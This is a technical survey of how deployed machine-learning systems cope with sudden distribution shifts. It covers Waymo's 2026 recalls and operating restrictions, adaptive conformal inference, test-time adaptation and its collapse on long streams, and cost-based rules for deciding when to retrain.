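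Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks that the company had introduced as a precaution. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives described better staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people they had added. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless-car companies to let emergency services reach a human within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has also created emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

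### Restricting where the system runs

Sometimes operators can keep a system running except in the conditions it handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down, and drove on into water too deep to cross. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its driverless cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It did this through weather controls and map changes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. It could impose the restrictions within hours because it could already change the maps and weather limits without changing the driving software.

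Construction zones were a harder problem. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 cars and installed software that recognises construction zones better and slows the cars when they may be in one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Freeway rides for passengers returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*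 (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

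Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The remedy for closed lanes was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

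The restrictions worked, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. The repairs were less reliable, as cars entered closed lanes again after each of the first two. But restrictions also reduce useful service, and a narrower restriction that excludes only known construction zones does not protect against closures missing from the map.

These failures occurred in a system with a good safety record. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than comparable human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, independently found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In the same study, crashes serious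 enough for a person to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and 4% more frequent in Austin, where there were few data.

Neither result establishes how well the cars cope with shocks. The institute's data end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public in California, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so data from past driving may not reflect how today's cars perform. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so these figures would not include them. The figures would also not include a delay to an ambulance.

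### Answering only where the system is confident

A classifier can refuse to answer when its highest class probability is below, say, 90%, and a forecasting model can do so when the range of likely outcomes is too wide to act on. Operators must choose the threshold in advance and decide who handles the refused cases. After a shock, however, the model's confidence may be as wrong as its answers. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones greatly underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength, and its output gave no indication that the forecast was unreliable. If confidence does fall, the share of refused cases may jump from 4% to 40%, and the people who receive them will have more than they can handle, as happened in San Francisco.

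*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed adaptive conformal inference, which corrects a system's stated uncertainty according to its recent mistakes. For a model that forecasts a shop's daily sales, for example, ordinary conformal inference might rank 1,000 past errors by size and use the 900th smallest as the margin on either side of each new forecast. As long as new cases resemble old ones, about 90% of outcomes fall inside this interval, matching the target miss rate, α, of 10%.

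After a shock, the intervals miss more often. The adaptive method therefore replaces α with a working value α_t when it chooses the margin, and updates this value after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ sets the speed of adjustment, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss. Suppose sales suddenly become erratic and four of the next five outcomes fall outside:

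| Day | α_t | Margin (rank among 1,000 past errors) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900th smallest | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 905th | Miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 909th | Hit |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 909th | Miss |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 913th | Miss |
| 6 | 0.0825 | 918th | |

The margin has barely changed. With γ = 0.05, the same outcomes would lower α_t to 0.055 after one day, 0.010 after two and below zero after four, but a few unlucky days in normal times would lower it just as much. When α_t is below zero, no past error is large enough to serve as the margin, so the method gives an unlimited interval, which always contains the true value.

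Because an unlimited interval always counts as a hit, α_t can never fall below −γ. For the same reason in reverse, it can never rise above 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then shows that hits and misses must balance in the long run:

| (1/T) Σ err_t − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

This bound holds for any data, including a shock of any size. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, so after 10,000 cases the miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. The same sum gives a tighter limit on excess misses alone. If α_t is 0.1 when the shock arrives, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the cases that follow by at most 21. But the guarantee covers only the average, and nearly all of these extra misses could fall in the first 23 days after the shock, when the shop most needs a good forecast.

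The guarantee also doesn't make the intervals useful. If a shock is so large that every finite interval misses, and the shop never updates its list of past errors, α_t drops below zero after 23 days. The method soon settles into a cycle of one finite interval that misses and nine unlimited ones that cannot miss. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but the shop has no idea how much to order. The intervals reflect how poor the model's forecasts are, and only a better model can make them narrower again. Until then, the shop can at least use them to decide when to switch to its fallback.

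Both the list of past errors and the model can be kept current. When Gibbs and Candès predicted stock volatility, they refitted the forecasting model every day to the latest 1,250 trading days. Coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined. These included the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, where intervals with a fixed α failed. But they measured coverage over two-year windows, which can hide weeks of very poor coverage. In a second test, they replayed the 2020 US presidential election with about 3,000 counties reporting in order of time zone. Fixed intervals missed too often whenever a new time zone began to report, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed near 90%.

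Later work tries to shorten the adjustment. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over short periods and adapts to shifts of varying size without knowing the size in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors used to build the intervals. It does not change the update of α_t, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

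The update still requires outcomes, and Gibbs and Candès designed it for cases where each outcome arrives before the next prediction. At BGL BNP Paribas, labels take about 10 days, so α_t would not begin to respond to a shock until then. A lender waiting to see which borrowers default within two years would keep reporting 90% confidence for most of that time, even if the economy had changed.

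## Adapting a running model on unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself using only the inputs that arrive after deployment, whereas adaptive conformal inference needs outcomes and changes only the model's stated uncertainty. Test-time adaptation can therefore start with the first batch of cases after a shock, possibly weeks before the operators have enough labels to retrain. Most of the evidence for test-time adaptation comes from image classifiers.

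### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

A neural network for images computes thousands of intermediate numbers, or features, such as how strongly an edge shows in one part of the picture. Many networks have normalisation layers that put each feature x on a common scale:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. After deployment, an ordinary network keeps using the μ and σ of its training data.

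Suppose an edge feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp photographs, so a strong edge that measures 14 normalises to +1. Blur then halves every value, so the mean falls to 5, the standard deviation to 2, and the same edge measures 7. With the old statistics, it normalises to −0.75, and the next layer receives a value that normally indicates a weak edge. Normalising with statistics from a batch of blurred photographs restores the value to +1.

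*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests this correction on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. At the highest level, new statistics raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%.

### Lowering the entropy of the predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step that also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. After each batch, Tent changes them slightly to reduce the average entropy of the predictions,

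H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99/1 prediction one of 0.06. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. Applied to a single image, the method could simply put all the probability on the likeliest class, so Tent uses whole batches, whose images share the same γ and β. On the larger ImageNet-C collection, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, against 49.9% for new statistics alone.

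A toy classifier shows how this can help or harm. It gives each photograph a score z and computes the probability of a dog as p = 1/(1 + e^−z). On clear photographs, every dog scores +2 and every cat −2, so the classifier gives each correct answer a probability of 88%. Suppose Tent adjusts only a shift β, which is added to every score. To lower the entropy, each photograph contributes a change in β proportional to z·p(1 − p), which is upward if the classifier currently answers "dog" and downward if it answers "cat". Now suppose noise lowers all the scores, and dogs and cats arrive in equal numbers.

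| Drop in all scores | Dog's score | Cat's score | Pull of a dog | Pull of a cat | Effect of Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −3 | +0.20 | −0.14 | β rises until the scores are back at +2 and −2 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.12 | −0.05 | β keeps falling |

After the larger drop, the classifier is 62% sure that each dog is a cat, and once β has fallen by another 2.5, it is 95% sure. Entropy falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A drop of 1.7 is even worse in one respect, because the classifier gets every photograph right until Tent moves β in the wrong direction.

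Wang and colleagues report a real failure of this kind. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. The losses in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment were much smaller. Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of 75 conditions, all mild changes such as slight fog or extra brightness, where the unadapted network was already at least about 90% accurate. Across all conditions, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but new statistics alone raised it by 12.2.

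### Collapse over long streams

In the toy example, a classifier that labels everything "cat" with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy. Real networks can drift towards this kind of solution over a long stream. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls it collapse when an adapting model becomes less accurate than the unadapted one.

Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), runs for 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, and gradually replaces one image corruption with another. On its easiest version, the unadapted network classified 34.1% of images correctly, while Tent averaged 3.9%. Recomputing only the normalization statistics for each batch gave 42.6% accuracy, because errors could not carry over from one batch to the next. All but one of the published methods they tested eventually collapsed, including some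 that had looked stable in shorter tests.

An early symptom of collapse is that the model predicts fewer and fewer different classes. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked this symptom on streams in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. With fast adaptation, two of three runs collapsed. Their remedy rescales a window of recent predictions so that every class receives about the same total probability, and the model learns from the rescaled predictions. With the remedy, no run collapsed, and average error fell from 86.8% to 48.1%. With slow adaptation, the remedy raised error slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%, probably because the stream was in fact unbalanced.

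### Filters, resets and fixed teachers

The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that adapting on high-entropy images can reduce accuracy. The EATA method therefore skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold (0.92 for ten classes) and images that are too similar to earlier ones. It also penalises large changes to important parameters. But an entropy filter cannot remove images that the model misclassifies confidently, and it may remove too many other images. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, EATA's accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average, and they attribute this small difference to the filter.

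Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, combines such filters with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches. The table gives average accuracy on CCC in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

With a different type of network, a vision transformer, EATA did collapse on the medium version, with 38.5% against 42.0% unadapted. RDumb reached 50.2%.

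A fixed schedule resets some models too late and others unnecessarily, and a full reset discards everything useful the model has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes a method that measures after each batch how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When this concentration exceeds its moving average, the method restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where the damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it resets.

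Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, an existing method that keeps mixing some of the original weights back in. On the hard version of CCC, average accuracy was 12.5% for ROID alone, 15.4% with a reset every 1,000 batches, and 22.2% with their method. When the corruptions changed at irregular intervals, the scheduled resets lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the new method reached 21.6%. Both the timing and the scope of the resets mattered. On one set of hard CCC streams, the full method averaged 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when the interval was fixed and 16.0% when every reset covered all layers. Even with the best of these results, the model misclassified nearly four in five images, so avoiding collapse does not make a model fit for use.

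Concentrated predictions can also be correct, for example when a camera sees only cars for an hour. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), whose method adapts the model on one image at a time, handles this case by storing one representative of each class. The method resets the model if it assigns more than a quarter of these representatives to a single class, regardless of what the camera sees.

Other methods run two copies of the network. The student learns to match the teacher's answers on altered versions of the same images, and the teacher slowly follows the student:

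θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student

This averaging smooths out individual errors, but persistent ones still reach the teacher. After 1,000 updates, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher, and after 10,000 less than 0.01%. Sójka, Masana and colleagues froze the teacher in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). In a simplified version on ImageNet-C, the student reached 28.8% accuracy with the frozen teacher and 27.3% with the moving one after a single pass through the corruptions. Over 20 passes, the figures were 31.3% and 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network.

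A frozen teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. For CoTTA, a teacher–student method, freezing the teacher cut accuracy over the same 20 passes from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher that updated more slowly also beat the frozen one over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, but was far less accurate than the frozen one by 100 passes. Averaged over five long benchmarks, RDumb was more accurate than the best frozen-teacher method with batches of 64 images (53.3% against 50.4%) and less accurate with batches of 10 (46.2% against 48.8%).

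### Stream length, type of shift and correlation

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent for 256 batches without a reset and saw no collapse. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Sójka and colleagues used the same benchmark and the same family of network, but repeated the sequence of corruptions 20 times, for about 47,000 batches. Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network. Other differences in settings may explain part of the gap, but 256 batches are very few for a test of collapse. RDumb would not have reached its first reset by then, and CCC lasts for about 117,000 batches.

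The gain also depends on the type of corruption. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, Tent gained 28 points on noise, 15 on blur and only 5 on weather effects such as fog and snow, which had done less damage before adaptation. An average over corruptions is therefore a poor guide to how much Tent would help a camera whose main problem is fog.

Correlation between successive images can ruin adaptation much sooner. If a whole batch shows the same dog, the batch mean contains the dog's features, and normalisation subtracts them. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10-C streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. The error rate was 44.1% without adaptation, 75.3% with Tent, and 75.4% with new normalisation statistics alone. Also duplicating images to imitate video raised Tent's error rate to 85.1%.

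One benchmark uses real video clips with added corruptions. With one frame per clip in random order, SHOT-IM had the lowest error rate of the methods tested, at 39.3% compared with 62.4% without adaptation. When whole clips arrived in sequence, its error rate rose to nearly 95%. RoTTA, which adapts on a stored, class-balanced selection of recent images, kept its error rate near 50%. Security cameras and cars produce this kind of sequence, so results on shuffled images are a poor guide to how a method will perform there.

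### Recovery complexity

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask how long a model needs to recover after a shift. They define recovery complexity τ(ε, δ) as the number of batches after which the probability that the model's excess error is above ε is at most δ at every later step. Excess error is measured against the model close to the original weights that minimises entropy or a similar label-free objective. That reference model may itself be inaccurate, so a system can recover by this definition and still be useless.

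The key assumption concerns two gradients, the directions in which a small change to the parameters raises each loss fastest. With ψ for the label-free loss and ℓ for the true loss,

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

The alignment α measures how much a step that lowers entropy also lowers the true loss, and ζ allows for some bias. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the data stay stable after the shift, that the losses are smooth, that correlations between batches die away quickly, and that the parameters remain near their starting point. If ζ is small enough for the chosen ε and δ, simple gradient updates then recover within a number of batches proportional to

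C / (B α² ε) × log[(Δ + ε) / ε]

B is the batch size, Δ is the size of the shift, and C is the factor by which correlation reduces the information in a batch. C is 1 for independent data. If C is 5, a batch of 64 images carries about as much information as 13 independent ones. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that learns from such gradients. Without bias, this bound has the same form except for the logarithm, so a better update rule could not make recovery much faster.

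They checked the formula in a simulation with one parameter and batches of 16 inputs.

| Alignment α | Batches to recover | Inputs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 322 | 5,152 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 1,232 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 304 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 64 |

Halving the alignment roughly quadruples the recovery time. Batch size makes little difference to the total number of inputs needed to recover. At α = 0.2, recovery took about 300 to 380 inputs for batches of 1 to 64.

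On ImageNet-C with shuffled images, Tent's alignment was 0.17 and accuracy rose by 14.7 points. Under strong correlation, alignment fell to −0.03, which violates the assumption, and accuracy dropped by 12.7 points. Across datasets, alignment did not predict the size of the gain. CIFAR-10-C had the largest gain, 23 points, with an alignment of only 0.07, while CIFAR-100-C gained 14 points with an alignment of 0.71. One likely reason is that much of Tent's benefit comes from the new statistics, which involve no gradient. Measuring α also requires true labels, so operators cannot calculate their own recovery time from unlabelled inputs.

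### Adaptation under time limits

Most experiments pause the input stream until the model has finished adapting. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured the effect of removing this pause. In their strictest test on ImageNet-C, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them, and any batch that arrives while the system is too busy is lost.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches served | Accuracy on served batches | Correct share of all images |
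|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97 ms | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited. It came first in only 29 of 240 tests with deadlines, penalties for delay or limits on total computing time. At a quarter of the maximum load, the ranking was almost the same as without deadlines, so a system with spare capacity can use the slower methods.

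Stopping adaptation early can also reduce accuracy. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed only one second of extra computation and then froze the model, five of the six gradient-based methods, including Tent, fell to 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. These methods had replaced the original normalisation statistics with averages over too few batches. SHOT-IM, which keeps the original statistics, held its accuracy at 32%.

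### When the correct answers change

Sreeram and colleagues point out that the field mostly tests covariate shift from image corruptions, which don't change the correct label. A photo of a dog, for example, should still be labelled "dog" when fog is added. Many real shocks do change the correct answers. In the earlier emergency department example, a cold and a new virus produce identical inputs, so any method that learns from inputs alone changes the software in the same way in both cases and cannot learn that patients with a cough now need admission.

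Entropy minimisation may reinforce an outdated rule. If a grocery model predicts a 90% chance that a store has eggs on a Tuesday morning, but panic buying has emptied the shelf, lowering the entropy pushes the prediction towards 100%. If class frequencies change, a method that assumes all classes are equally common will push the model away from the correct conclusion that influenza has become five times as common. Adaptation also lets anyone who can choose the model's inputs influence the model itself.

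Adaptation can also hide a lasting change from a monitor that tracks the model's errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in forecasting models that adapt using outcomes as they arrive. The models adjusted to a sustained change within one forecast horizon, so their errors soon looked normal, while the errors of the frozen original stayed high enough to reveal the change. When outcomes arrived with realistic delays, the frozen model was also more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons.

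Operators who adapt a model have good reason to keep a frozen copy running beside it, though this takes extra computation. The copy preserves evidence of a change and lets operators check whether adaptation is helping. To compare the two models' accuracy, they need labels only for a random sample of the cases on which the models disagree, because the other cases affect both models' accuracy equally.

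## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

After concept drift, a model eventually needs retraining on labelled cases. Retraining too often wastes computing, labelling and staff time, but errors accumulate if it happens too rarely. Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (2026) attributes this partly to a lack of evidence about when a more sophisticated rule does better.

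### The cost of a retraining schedule

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine the cost of errors and the cost of retraining in one formula. Over T periods, the total cost is

C = eN (αR + Σ E_t), with α = c / (eN)

- N is the number of predictions per period and e is the cost of one error, so eN is the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong.
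- c is the full cost of one retraining, including data, computing, staff and the risk of deploying a new model.
- R is the number of retrainings.
- E_t is the expected error rate in period t of the model then in use, and the sum runs over all T periods.

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every decision wrong for one period. If a model makes 1,000 decisions a week, each error costs $20 and a retraining costs $10,000, then α is 0.5 for a period of one week, and one retraining costs as much as 500 errors.

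Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule. Take two models trained one period apart and compare their error rates on the same data. If the difference never exceeds L, then

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

Over 24 months with α = 4 and L = 0.01, √(α/L) is 20, so the best schedule has at most four retrainings. The number is limited because each retraining has to save at least α, and a model trained k periods after its predecessor lowers the error rate by at most kL, only in the periods that remain.

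This limit is very loose. In the same example, retraining in month 12 lowers the error rate by at most 0.12 in each of the 13 remaining months, which saves at most 1.56. The last retraining in any schedule can save no more than that. When α is 4, dropping it always lowers the total cost, so the best number of retrainings is zero. When retraining is very cheap, the formula's limit can be too low by one. With T = 2 and α = 1.5L, retraining in the first period can save 2L, which is more than α, but the formula gives a limit below one.

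Teams also have to estimate L from past data, and a shock can make it much larger. If models trained just before and just after a shock differ by 0.10 instead of 0.01, the limit in the example rises from 4 to 17. A team that calculated the limit using data from calm years could wrongly rule out a retraining it needs.

### Forecasting the benefit of a new model

To use the cost formula, operators need the error rates of models that do not exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast these rates from a short history. In most of their experiments, models from seven past periods supplied 21 error rates on data from the same or later periods. A linear regression predicts future error rates from the model's training date, the date of the data, the gap between the two, and the latest change in the average inputs. Each prediction comes with a probability distribution.

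The method, called UPF, then adds up the likely costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including later retrainings. It retrains if doing so has the lower 95th-percentile cost, which favors the option whose bad outcomes would cost less. After every period, it refits the regression to the newly observed error rates.

An earlier method, CARA, estimates how stale the current model is. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the idea with a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, retraining does little for these customers. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on recent labelled cases that resemble the ones awaiting a prediction. For a case q, the staleness is the average of

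similarity(q, x) × loss(x)

over the recent labelled cases x. CARA subtracts the same quantity computed on the model's original training data, so that a case that was always hard does not trigger retraining. One version retrains when the staleness of a batch passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness does, and a third at a regular interval. CARA picks the threshold or interval that would have cost least on past data.

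In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's tests on electricity prices, CARA's threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN and 11.6 for DDM, two drift detectors that ignore the cost of retraining. Its total cost was 8% above that of the best schedule in hindsight, compared with 286% for ADWIN and 157% for DDM. But these figures favour CARA because they use its own staleness estimate instead of the true errors. CARA was also less accurate, at 68% compared with 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM. On a forest-cover dataset, its accuracy was 66%, compared with ADWIN's 80%. Part of this loss is deliberate, since the averages include settings where the cost of retraining was very high.

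Regol and colleagues compared UPF with CARA and several drift detectors using true error rates. They used five real datasets and two artificial ones, mostly with eight decisions each, and averaged the total cost over a range of α. UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh, flight delays. On four of the seven, including flight delays, UPF's cost was within half a percent of the best alternative's. The clearest gain was on wildlife photographs, where UPF's cost was 18% lower than the next best method's.

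The results for electricity prices show how each method responds to the price of retraining:

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA (threshold) | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrains equally often at both retraining costs because its rule does not depend on α. UPF comes close to the best schedule when retraining is expensive but retrains too rarely when retraining is cheap.

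UPF works only if past error rates help predict future ones. That is plausible for gradual drift, but a regression on 21 observations from a calm period cannot predict a pandemic. It can react only after the first high error rates have been measured, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly operators get labels.

### Steady decay and sudden jumps

If a model decays at a steady rate, operators can calculate the best interval directly. Let the error rate rise by β per period after each retraining. Over an interval of τ periods, the extra errors add up to βτ²/2. Adding the price of one retraining and dividing by τ gives the average cost per period:

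α/τ + βτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −α/τ² + β/2, equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2α/β)

With α = 0.5 and an error rate that rises by a quarter of a percentage point per week (β = 0.0025), the best retraining interval is √400 = 20 weeks. By then the error rate has risen by five percentage points. In the dollar example above, retraining and the extra errors each cost an average of $500 a week.

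The interval does not have to be exact. Retraining every 10 weeks or every 40 raises the combined cost only 25% above its minimum. The interval grows with the square root of α, so a team that overestimates α by a factor of four doubles the interval and incurs the same 25% increase. Regol and colleagues likewise found on one dataset that α had to be far off before UPF's total cost rose by more than 1%, and that overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

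This calculation no longer holds after a shock. If the error rate suddenly jumps by 0.10, the model makes 100 extra errors a week, which cost $2,000. A retraining that removes the jump pays for itself in 0.5/0.10 = 5 weeks. If the team keeps to its schedule, it waits 10 weeks on average and loses $20,000. If the shock comes just after a retraining, it waits 20 weeks and loses $40,000.

The five weeks start only when the new model is running, because the old one makes the predictions until then. With the 38-day delay at BGL BNP Paribas, a shock would have to last more than ten weeks for the retraining to pay for itself at this price.

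Retraining too early can also waste money. Suppose a model trained on one week of post-shock data removes 6 of the 10 points, and one trained on four weeks removes all 10. Using the early model until the later one is ready saves 0.06 a week for three weeks, or 0.18, which is less than the 0.5 it costs. The team does better to use a fallback rule until week four and retrain once.

Operators also have to decide while they are still unsure whether anything has changed. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when

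P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of staying with an outdated model

In the example, staying with the outdated model for 20 weeks costs 2.0, so a 25% probability of a shift justifies retraining. If the next scheduled retraining is six weeks away, the probability must exceed 83%. The article also suggests assuming a higher prior probability of a shift during turbulent periods and around known events such as price changes, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet times.

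### Schedules, drift triggers and evidence of harm

A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan, but *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that it is rarely a real decision rule, because it doesn't account for what the current model is losing. The paper instead compares the deployed model with a shadow copy that keeps learning, and uses the gap between them to decide when a refresh is worthwhile.

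A drift trigger retrains a model when its data change. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) tests a trigger that combines four measures of change in the inputs with two measures of performance, and retrains when their weighted sum passes a threshold. Across seven anomaly-detection datasets, accuracy averaged 75%, the same as with a fixed schedule. The trigger retrained the model 1.4 times on average, compared with 3 times under the schedule, and lowered the computing cost from 161 units to 108. Retraining after any detected drift had a computing cost of 131 units. Without retraining, accuracy averaged 69%, but it varied so much between datasets that the benefit of retraining is uncertain.

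Retraining less often explains only part of such savings, because timing also matters. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a policy that learns from experience when retraining is worthwhile. When labels arrived late, a conservative version of the policy did better than common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, consider recalibration as well as retraining. Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. Their rule does nothing while drift is small. Under moderate drift, it recalibrates only if the probabilities have become inaccurate. Under severe drift, it always retrains, and also recalibrates if performance has fallen. They assigned a cost of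 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration, then tested the rule on 1.35 million loans, with one decision a year from 2010 to 2018.

Retraining every year cost 45 units and gave an average AUROC of 0.661. The rule retrained once and recalibrated twice, and reached 0.641, while a model that was never updated reached 0.608. Rahman and Tabassum put the rule's cost at 12 units, but one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 at their prices, so the 12 may include an initial training.

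The comparison favors the rule because the rule's thresholds were chosen using the same nine years on which it was tested. The comparison also assumes that each year's defaults are known before the next year begins, although borrowers can default years after taking out a loan. Its cost estimate excludes losses from prediction errors, and a large lender could lose far more from the drop of 0.02 in AUROC than it saves on retraining.

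Calibrating every year lowered the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, but it made performance fluctuate more from year to year than it did without any updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new calibration partly fitted the noise in one year's data.

A stricter approach uses true labels to check the current error before deciding whether to retrain. The controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) monitors inputs and requests more labels when the inputs look unusual. It uses a random sample of recent labelled cases to compute an upper confidence bound on the current error rate. While the bound stays below 20%, the controller may recalibrate the model or make a lightweight adaptation. Once the bound exceeds that limit, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or a retraining, with a minimum wait between retrainings.

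The table gives the results on microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, where each change of hospital brings a shift.

| Policy | Cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
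| Controller with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

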